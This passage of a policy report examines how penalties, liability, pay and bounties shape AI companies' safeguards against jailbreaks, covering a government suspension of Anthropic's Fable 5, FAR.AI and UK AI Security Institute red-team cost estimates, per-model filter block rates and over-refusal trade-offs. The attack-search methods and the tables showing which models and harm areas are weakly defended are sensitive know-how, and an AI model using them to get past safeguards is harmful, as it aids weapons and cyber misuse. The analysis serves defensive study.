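| US export-control order | Loss of a model until the government lifts the order | About $490 million for 18 days, if the model brings in a fifth of revenue and no customers switch to the company's other models |

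California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company can suffer a jailbreak without breaking any of these rules. The EU law comes closer to regulating safeguards, because it requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also demand that a company withdraw a model, but it has only been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

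No federal law sets a standard for safeguards. None of the three major proposals in Congress had become law by early December 2026. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but that liability might not cover harm that a jailbreaker intended.

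*AISN #79* reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the government would consider dangerous enough to act on.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

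Three days later, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The US government had apparently never before made a company withdraw a commercial AI product, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

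The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side the next day. He said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks argued that such a bypass had to be serious because it gave the public a route to Mythos, which Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. In his view, the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

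Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the standard behind this order to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

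The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best argument, because a jailbreak adds little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't show whether the method would also have worked for more dangerous requests. On the alleged refusal, Anthropic later said only that it moved quickly to fix the bypass. Both sides could be right if Amodei first thought the flaw too minor to fix and changed his mind after losing the model. That would be a clear example of a company putting more effort into defence because it had more at stake.

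Other possible motives for the order make the case harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon after a disagreement over autonomous weapons, and it opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Sacks denied that earlier clashes influenced the order. But rival companies could reasonably have concluded that quarrelling with the government was at least as risky as having weak safeguards.

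### What the order did to safeguards

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

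Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, began setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock, and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

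So Anthropic did more after a large loss, but the 99% figure covers a single method, and the company had already made a bigger effort before the order. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also set its classifiers to block more requests that were probably harmless than in any earlier launch. Fear of government action may have influenced these decisions, but so may the model's unusual skill at hacking.

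Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the AI company that has received the heaviest penalty over a jailbreak had unusually good defences.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) also notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

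In biology, however, Anthropic soon relaxed its safeguards. In August it cut the number of blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could help make weapons, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly gives models a set of 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, which still left more than two in five unanswered.

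There is little sign that the order quickly improved safeguards at rival companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as its successor in the July tests, so OpenAI's defences were probably strong before the order. Google's and xAI's models were still easy to jailbreak a month after the order, but a month is a short time to rebuild safeguards, and neither company had lost a model.

The industry did start work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft, which it began with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has four criteria:

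- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the standard ratings for software vulnerabilities. If governments used such a scale, a company would lose little over a minor jailbreak and a lot over a serious one, so it would have a better reason to work on the serious ones. The obvious weakness is that companies would help write the scale governments used to judge them.

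The order also gave companies a reason to check users' nationality rather than strengthen their safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for this. With such checks, Anthropic could have kept its American customers without fixing the jailbreak. British payment firms faced a similar choice between preventing fraud and getting better at rejecting claims.

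### Pricing a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the July tests. They gathered 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The team tried the attacks on four models, with requests for help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

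Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they worked in three rounds:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests in each area and kept it for that area if at least half succeeded.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the area. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

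| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert's attacks that were universal | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost per jailbreak is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, so it cost about $3,700 in total. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 were probably close variations of each other.

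Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time, tests the promising ones properly and stops at the first that works reliably. After a correction for near-duplicates, the estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models.

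For the two strongest models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using this method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This figure depends largely on the size of the test. Even if a thousand random attacks all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about three in a thousand. A cost of $14,000 also would not deter an attacker like the criminal described earlier, who sought at least $1.5 million from one business.

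The figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so someone without them would probably pay more. But the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these attacks can be more powerful. The automated graders missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers found, but wrongly counted only 2% of failures as successes. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate. These limits affect the prices more than the ranking, which stayed the same when the researchers changed the assumptions behind their estimate.

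### Timing an expert

The UK AI Security Institute measures defences by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. As described earlier, this time rose from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for a later one, about a fortyfold increase. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the expert testing the first model only had to find and apply a publicly known attack, whereas the second model required a new one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from blocking attacks that anyone could look up. This is still valuable, because the Institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts to develop a new attack.

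Both times are for requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies also differ, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The fortyfold increase therefore comes from comparing two models in one area, and the Institute found much less progress in other areas.

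The time an attack takes also depends on the expert's skill, and Davies says that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved. If so, defences may have improved more than the seven hours spent on a later model would suggest. Seven hours of expert work would probably cost far less than $14,000, which is another reason to treat FAR.AI's figure as a limit of its random search. The two tests used different models, though, and the newer ones may be harder to break. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after thousands of hours of testing by several groups, including the Institute.

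### Later tests

The company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these results for newly released models:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success on biological weapons after about 24 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. Google's safeguards are still weaker, but the gap is much smaller than in July. Google may not have caught up, though, because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on three-quarters of all requests.

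The same difference probably explains most of an apparent conflict in the July results. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation and found no model fully resistant. But FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology. A model can leak some dangerous answers without having a weakness that an attacker can use reliably.

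Outside testing can also lead to quick repairs. SecureBio examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including a version without the separate filters that screen biological requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without these filters rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every such request. The flaw probably never put the public at much risk, because the versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout, but OpenAI still fixed it without any fine or lawsuit.

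### Money, skill and priorities

A shortage of money can't explain Google's results, because its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, far more than Anthropic or OpenAI. The size of the possible fine doesn't explain them either, since 3% of that revenue is more than $10 billion. The European Commission couldn't yet impose such a fine in July 2026, but a company that expected to face one within weeks already had a reason to prepare. Google may still have less at stake because it would keep its advertising business if it lost its main model for a month, whereas a company that sells little besides AI could be in serious trouble.

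More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

Nor does a lack of skill seem to be the main problem. FAR.AI says that defences exist for every type of weakness it found and that other companies already use them. The more telling evidence is that Google and xAI defended some areas much better than others. Timm and colleagues sent each model dangerous requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked them before the model could answer. For the more technical requests, the results were:

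| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 81% | 97% | 81% |
| Chemical | 100% | 3% | 3% | 39% |
| Cyber | 100% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Explosives | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 20% | 0% | 3% |

All four companies blocked most of the biological requests. Google and xAI blocked none of the requests about cyberattacks and explosives at this stage, although their models refused most of them. Both companies evidently knew how to build such a filter and chose where to use it. Other defences can also work well. OpenAI blocked only 3% of the chemical requests early, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for its model in that area.

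Companies might neglect some areas because filters there would block too many legitimate requests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that areas with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. The risk of blocking legitimate requests is a plausible reason for weak cyber defences, since programmers look for software flaws every day to fix them. For radiological and nuclear weapons, low priority seems a better explanation. FAR.AI's expert reviewers agreed that the technical requests in that area clearly served harmful purposes, but Google blocked none of them in advance and xAI blocked 3%.

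Some companies don't block even known attacks. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. Blocking the old jailbreak would presumably have taken little work. But DeepSeek lets anyone download the model, and users can easily remove the safeguards from their own copies, so the company has less to gain from protecting its own service.

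The strength of a company's safeguards also depends on how long it has worked on them. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A company that started later could be investing just as much and still have weaker safeguards.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

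The calculation of the best level of defence has so far included only the money spent on defence and the harm from successful attacks. For AI safeguards, it must also include the harmless requests they block.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 11 defences on six small, freely available models. The defence that blocked the most harmful requests made the model examine each request before answering. It reduced the share of unsafe requests that Google's Gemma accepted from 11% to zero, but it also made Gemma refuse more than half of a set of safe requests that contained sensitive words. Other defences made models less accurate or much more expensive to run. These problems are probably smaller for large companies, which can afford to train better filters.

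An invented example shows how the same trade-off can lead a company to defend too little or too much. Suppose a company receives a million requests about computer security, 100 of which are dangerous, and can choose between two settings for its filter:

| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Strict | 99 | About 30,000 |

The strict setting blocks about 2,200 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops. If a wrongly blocked request costs users and the company $1 in total, the strict setting is better for society when a dangerous answer does more than about $2,200 of harm on average.

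Suppose the company bears half the cost of wrongly blocked requests, through lost business, but only 1% of the harm from dangerous answers. It will choose the strict setting only if a dangerous answer does more than about $110,000 of harm. If the harm falls between the earlier figure and this one, the company's safeguards are too loose. This is the same externality that leads firms to spend too little on protecting customers' data, and it doesn't depend on what jailbreakers have to lose.

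A harsh and unpredictable penalty can instead make a company's safeguards too strict. Suppose each dangerous answer also carries a one in 100,000 chance of a suspension that costs the company $490 million. That adds $4,900 to the company's expected loss per dangerous answer, so it will choose the strict setting even if a typical dangerous answer does only $1,000 of harm. Programmers would then lose more from wrongly blocked requests than the public would gain in safety. If Anthropic is right that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor, the new classifier may be an example of this.

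### What companies reveal about their safeguard teams

The companies in FAR.AI's tests do not seem to publish the size or budget of their safeguard teams. Anthropic was unusually specific in saying that it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards, but it did not say how many there were originally or how long the extra staff stayed.

Without these figures, it is hard to test the claim, made by both Davies and FAR.AI, that some safeguards are stronger because companies invested more in them. Davies's team has worked closely with several of the companies, so he has probably seen more of their effort than the public has. The public's main evidence that a company has worked hard on its safeguards is that they are difficult to break, but better methods, an earlier start or a greater willingness to refuse legitimate requests could also explain this.

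## Holding defenders personally responsible: liability, pay and bounties

Security officers who could lose their jobs or savings over a breach have more reason to prevent one, but also more reason to hide one or buy insurance. The evidence so far comes mostly from surveys, and it is stronger that officers protect themselves than that they protect their companies more. Bonuses tied to security have been small, and nobody has shown that they work. Bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks have clearer results, probably because a company can check whether a jailbreak works.

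### Uber and the cost of hiding a breach

In 2014 a hacker took data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers, using a login key that someone had left in publicly visible code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how American companies handle data, began investigating. The next year Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

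In October 2016 hackers found the same kind of key in Uber's private code and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, Sullivan and his staff did not tell the FTC. They tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as research. The money came from Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people for reporting flaws. Sullivan's team realised that the theft would look bad after what Uber had told the FTC about encryption. When a new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

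A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). The appeals court upheld both convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case (*Order List*, 29 June 2026). Prosecutors charged no other Uber executive and gave immunity to a company lawyer who testified against Sullivan (Fortune, 2022).

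Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it, and the two kinds of penalty have very different effects. Suppose an officer loses *D* when a breach becomes known, and a further *C* if he tried to hide it. If a hidden breach comes out with probability *q*, hiding it costs him *q*(*D* + *C*) on average, while reporting it costs him *D*. If he cares only about his own losses, he will hide it when

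*C* < *D* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

For example, if he would lose $200,000 from a breach and one in five hidden breaches is discovered, he will report it only if the punishment for hiding it exceeds $800,000. If his employer doubles that loss, the threshold doubles to $1.6 million. So giving defenders more to lose from a breach can make them hide more failures, unless the punishment for hiding or the chance of discovery rises too. Sullivan's conviction raised the expected punishment for hiding, which should have made other officers readier to report.

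### SolarWinds and the fear of written records

The other well-known case ended without a penalty. In 2020 hackers linked to Russia used software from the Texas company SolarWinds in an attack that affected hundreds of companies and several federal agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors by playing down the risks and the attack. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* describes the suit as the SEC's first such case against a computer security executive.

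Prentice reports for Reuters that a judge dismissed many of the charges. The SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion" and says the decision does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on other cases.

Industry leaders had feared that the SEC would use companies' honest risk assessments against them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Security officers might then stop writing down the weaknesses they found, which would make those weaknesses harder to fix. The worry is reasonable, since lawyers already discourage written reports after a breach for fear that they will be used against the company. But this prediction would be difficult to test, because there is no record of what officers chose not to write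 down.

Brown, like Sullivan, faced charges over what outsiders were told about his company's security, so neither case shows what would happen if officers were personally liable for weak defences.

### Losing the job

Dismissal is a much more common penalty than prosecution. Banker and Feng (2019), in *The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover*, found that a breach caused by weaknesses in a firm's systems made its chief information officer 72% more likely to lose their job. Breaches caused by fraud or human error, such as an employee losing a laptop, had no such effect. The study covered 348 firms and excluded executives who had retired or been promoted, according to their article for the LSE. Boards seem to punish officers mainly for failures within their control. A penalty has to work this way to encourage effort, because an officer who expects to be blamed for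 everything gains little by being careful.

However, replacing the person in charge does not seem to prevent the next breach. Say and Vasudeva (2020), in *Learning from Digital Failures*, followed 8,760 listed American firms from 2005 to 2016. Firms were more likely to replace their chief technology officer after a breach, but those that did were not significantly less likely to be breached again. Say and Vasudeva suggest some of the departing officers were scapegoats. Firms that sold off unrelated businesses had fewer repeat breaches, perhaps because a simpler company can apply the same security everywhere.

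The threat of dismissal may still make technology chiefs more careful before a breach, but a study of what firms do after a breach would not detect this effect. Measuring it would require comparing firms that differ in how readily they dismiss people.

### What security chiefs report

Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 650 chief information security officers and found that 78% were concerned about their own liability for incidents, up from 56% the previous year, according to Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier*. Their actual risk may be falling, at least in the United States. Expert Insights' *CISO Burnout Hits Breaking Point As Fears Of Personal Legal Liability Grow* reports a prediction by the security organisation RSAC that American officers will have less to fear from 2026, because the SEC has narrowed its enforcement.

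Some of this worry may have led to better protection. The security company BlackFog surveyed 400 IT decision-makers in the US and UK. Security Magazine reports that 41% thought personal liability had made boards take security more seriously, but only 10% said the board's support had brought a bigger budget. In a survey by the technology company Fastly, 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the past year because of concern about officers' liability. About 40% were giving security chiefs more say in board strategy, according to ITPro's *How enterprises are adapting to personal liability rules*. Nearly as many promised closer scrutiny of disclosure documents, and the same number had improved legal support for security staff.

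The share of security chiefs covered by their company's liability insurance rose from 40% to 70% in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Execs Get Insurance, Legal Counsel Perks Amid Higher Risks* (2025). In a survey of 400 security leaders by the company Panaseer, 72% were taking out personal insurance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISOs Turn to Indemnity Insurance as Breach Pressure Mounts*.

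Insurance removes part of the personal stake that liability creates, so it could make officers less careful, like the insured warehouse owner who hires no patrols. But it may also make them more honest. Liability policies generally don't cover deliberate crimes, so in the formula above, insurance lowers what an officer loses by reporting a breach (*D*) but leaves most of the penalty for hiding one (*C*) in place.

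Officers may be under pressure to hide problems from their own employers too. In BlackFog's survey, 34% called the prosecution of individuals a "no-win" situation, in which they would suffer inside the company for reporting failings and face prosecution if they did not. BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability* reports that cases of personal liability had given 70% a worse opinion of the job. But people who think less of the job may not resign, and only 15% thought the threat of prosecution would deter people from becoming security chiefs.

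All of these survey results except Bloomberg Law's figures come from companies that sell security products or related services, which worried security chiefs are more likely to buy. The surveys also record what people said, which may differ from what their companies did.

### Microsoft's pay plan

A company can give its executives more to lose, without involving the courts, by tying their pay to security. In 2024 a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" after a serious attack. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024) reports that security also became part of employees' performance reviews.

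For the chief executive, Satya Nadella, the amount at stake is small. Microsoft's 2025 report to shareholders gives enough detail to work out an upper limit:

1. More than 95% of his target pay depended on performance, so his salary was less than 5% of it.
2. His target cash bonus was three times his salary, or less than 15% of target pay.
3. Only 30% of the bonus depended on how well he ran the company in ways other than meeting financial targets. That is less than 4.5% of target pay.
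4. Security was one of three categories within that 30%. If the three counted equally, it made up less than 1.5%.

The rest of his performance pay was a stock award that depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business, with an adjustment for how Microsoft's shares did against the market. Other top executives had somewhat more at stake. For an executive with a target bonus of two and a half times salary, the part that included security could reach about 11% of target pay.

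Nadella's actual pay followed a similar pattern. He asked for a smaller cash bonus for the financial year that ended in June 2024, because of the security failures, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by more than half, to $79 million. In 2026 it was $90.6 million, down from the year before. *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that drop to weaker revenue from the games business Xbox.

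After the announcement, Microsoft reported in September 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security programme. But the review board's criticism, a congressional hearing and the risk of losing government customers also gave it reason to improve security, so it is impossible to say how much the pay plan contributed. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations, though a single attack is weak evidence that the programme failed.

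### Bonuses elsewhere, and employees who own shares

Other companies have cut bonuses after a breach, also by modest amounts. After criminals stole data on millions of Qantas customers in 2025, the airline cut its chief executive's bonus by A$250,000, about 4% of the total pay she would otherwise have received. Her total pay still rose from A$4.4 million to A$6.3 million, according to SecureWorld's *Qantas CEO's Bonus Docked After Cyber Breach* (2025).

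Studies disagree about whether this is typical. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that firms cut chief executives' bonuses after an attack. Research described by Warwick Business School found that the heads of attacked firms were more likely than their rivals to get a pay rise. Those rises came several years after the breach, according to COVER's *Firms pay bosses more and shareholders less after a cybersecurity breach*. The two findings could both be right if boards cut bonuses at first and raised pay later. If so, a chief executive who expects to stay for years has little reason to worry about losing pay over a breach.

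Companies can also give ordinary employees a stake through shares. In *From Shares to Shields*, Karimi (2024) found that American firms with employee share plans had fewer data breaches if a larger proportion of staff took part. The value of the shares per employee made no significant difference once Karimi controlled for how many people held them.

This result is awkward for the premise that people work harder when they have more to lose. By Karimi's figures, the average participant held $130,000 in shares, and news of a breach typically lowered the share price by 0.8%, or about $1,000 per person. Even if one firm in a hundred had such a breach each year, which is more than Karimi's sources suggest, each participant's expected loss would be only $10 a year, and one careful employee could prevent only a fraction of that. Karimi attributes the result to owners monitoring each other, so that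 the number of owners matters more than the size of their holdings. Alternatively, firms that share ownership widely may be better run in other ways.

### Pay and promotion at AI companies

No leading AI developer is publicly known to tie pay or promotion to how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. Microsoft, which develops AI models, includes security indicators in its pay plan, but they cover cybersecurity in general. AI companies rarely publish their promotion decisions, so they may well consider safeguards without outsiders knowing.

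Many employees of AI companies own shares or options, which give them a financial reason to prevent some jailbreaks. An engineer at Anthropic, for example, had such a reason to prevent the one that led to the suspension of Fable 5. But the value of the shares depends much more on sales than on harm to outsiders, and delaying a launch to fix a safeguard may lower it. This is why the proposal mentioned earlier would pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares.

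### Choosing what to reward

In *Incentive Compensation and Cybersecurity* (2025), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, consultants at Willis Towers Watson ask whether boards should "pay employees for non-events or penalize for the inevitable". The choice is hard because a year without a breach may be due to good security, luck or a failure to notice one, and even a good team will have a breach eventually.

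A safeguard team has the same problem. Suppose an AI company pays its team a bonus for keeping the number of known jailbreaks low, and a new model has 20 distinct weaknesses:

| | Team tests very little | Team tests thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses the team finds and fixes | 1 | 15 |
| Weaknesses outsiders report | 2 | 1 |
| Total known | 3 | 16 |
| Still undiscovered | 17 | 4 |

The lazy team gets the bonus, although its model is much less safe. The count is a poor measure of effort, as it is for inspectors paid by the number of offenders they catch, but here the team also controls how hard anyone looks. The company could avoid this by rewarding the team for how well each model withstands a fixed period of attack by outsiders. The team would then want to find as many weaknesses as possible beforehand.

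A team that is held responsible only for successful attacks will also block too much. In the earlier example, a strict filter stopped 9 more dangerous requests than a loose one and blocked about 20,000 more harmless ones. An engineer who is blamed for dangerous answers but never hears about wrong refusals will choose the strict filter, even if the dangerous answers do little harm. A filter that blocked everything would be safer still for the engineer. The officers at Guantanamo were in much the same position.

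Basing a bonus on both refusals of harmless requests and dangerous answers works only if the two can be measured about equally well. Holmström and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure draw effort away from one that isn't. Refusals of harmless requests happen every day, and customers complain about them. A dangerous answer may do its harm months later, if at all, and the harm may never be traced to the model. A bonus based on both could therefore mainly reward reducing refusals. When important parts of a job are this hard to measure, a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

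### Paying friendly attackers

A bounty is a payment to an outsider who breaks a defence and reports how. It gives attackers a reason to tell the company, and it gives the company a measure of its safeguards that its own team does not control. The company has to permit the attack beforehand. Uber paid hackers who had already stolen its data, and the Ninth Circuit held that an agreement signed later could not make the break-in legal.

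Anthropic has published unusually full results from a 2024 bounty program. It invited testers to attack a set of filters called constitutional classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this early version refused too many harmless requests to be very useful, which partly explains the result.

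Anthropic then built a version that refused far less and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

That comes to about $15 per hour of attack, far less than a company would pay professional testers. Most participants earned nothing, and many presumably took part for the challenge, like the hobbyists described earlier. The company can't count on the same turnout for every model.

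In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in another programme. OpenAI's programmes for biological and chemical risks that year used the same figure. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several different jailbreaks. Participants had to apply or be invited, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. The agreement keeps dangerous methods out of public view, but it also prevents outsiders from using the bounty to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

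Paying only the first tester to succeed encourages quick reporting, but it gives the others little reason to look for a second method once they expect someone else to win, even though the company would need to fix both. Paying for every sufficiently different method would avoid this problem, but the total cost would be higher and harder to predict.

Bounties attract people who would earn less from their jailbreaks elsewhere. A $25,000 bounty may delight a hobbyist, but it would not tempt someone who plans to extort $1.5 million. Bounties can still reduce the extortionist's chances if a hobbyist finds the same method first. The bounty must also make up for the work of writing a report and the risk that the company will call the finding a duplicate or too narrow. A safeguard team that pays bounties from its own budget has an obvious reason to dismiss findings in this way.

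### Power to stop a release

Raising someone's stake has little effect if he can't change the outcome. If an engineer expects a weak safeguard to fail but has no say over the release date, a larger penalty only gives him a reason to put his objection in writing. He might do more to prevent the failure if he had the power to delay the release.

Some companies have given their boards the power to delay a model's release. In September 2024 OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Members of such a committee don't depend on the launch for promotion, but they know less than the engineers, so they rely on staff to tell them about problems. The committee would help most if staff could report problems to it directly.

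Published scores from independent tests could give managers a reason to listen. FAR.AI's ranking of four models lets customers and regulators compare safeguards, much as the Car Theft Index compared cars. But publicity had little effect on British banks, and published scores would probably work better if large customers or insurers required a minimum score.

### Reporting without blame

Staff who report problems may have a lot to lose. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported it. California's SB 53 now forbids large AI developers from retaliating against employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel.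 These rules mainly protect people who report their employer, and employees who have made a mistake themselves need a different kind of protection.

American aviation provides this. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs it, so reports don't go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn. If a pilot broke a rule, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four main conditions:

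- he sent in the report within ten days
- the violation was not deliberate
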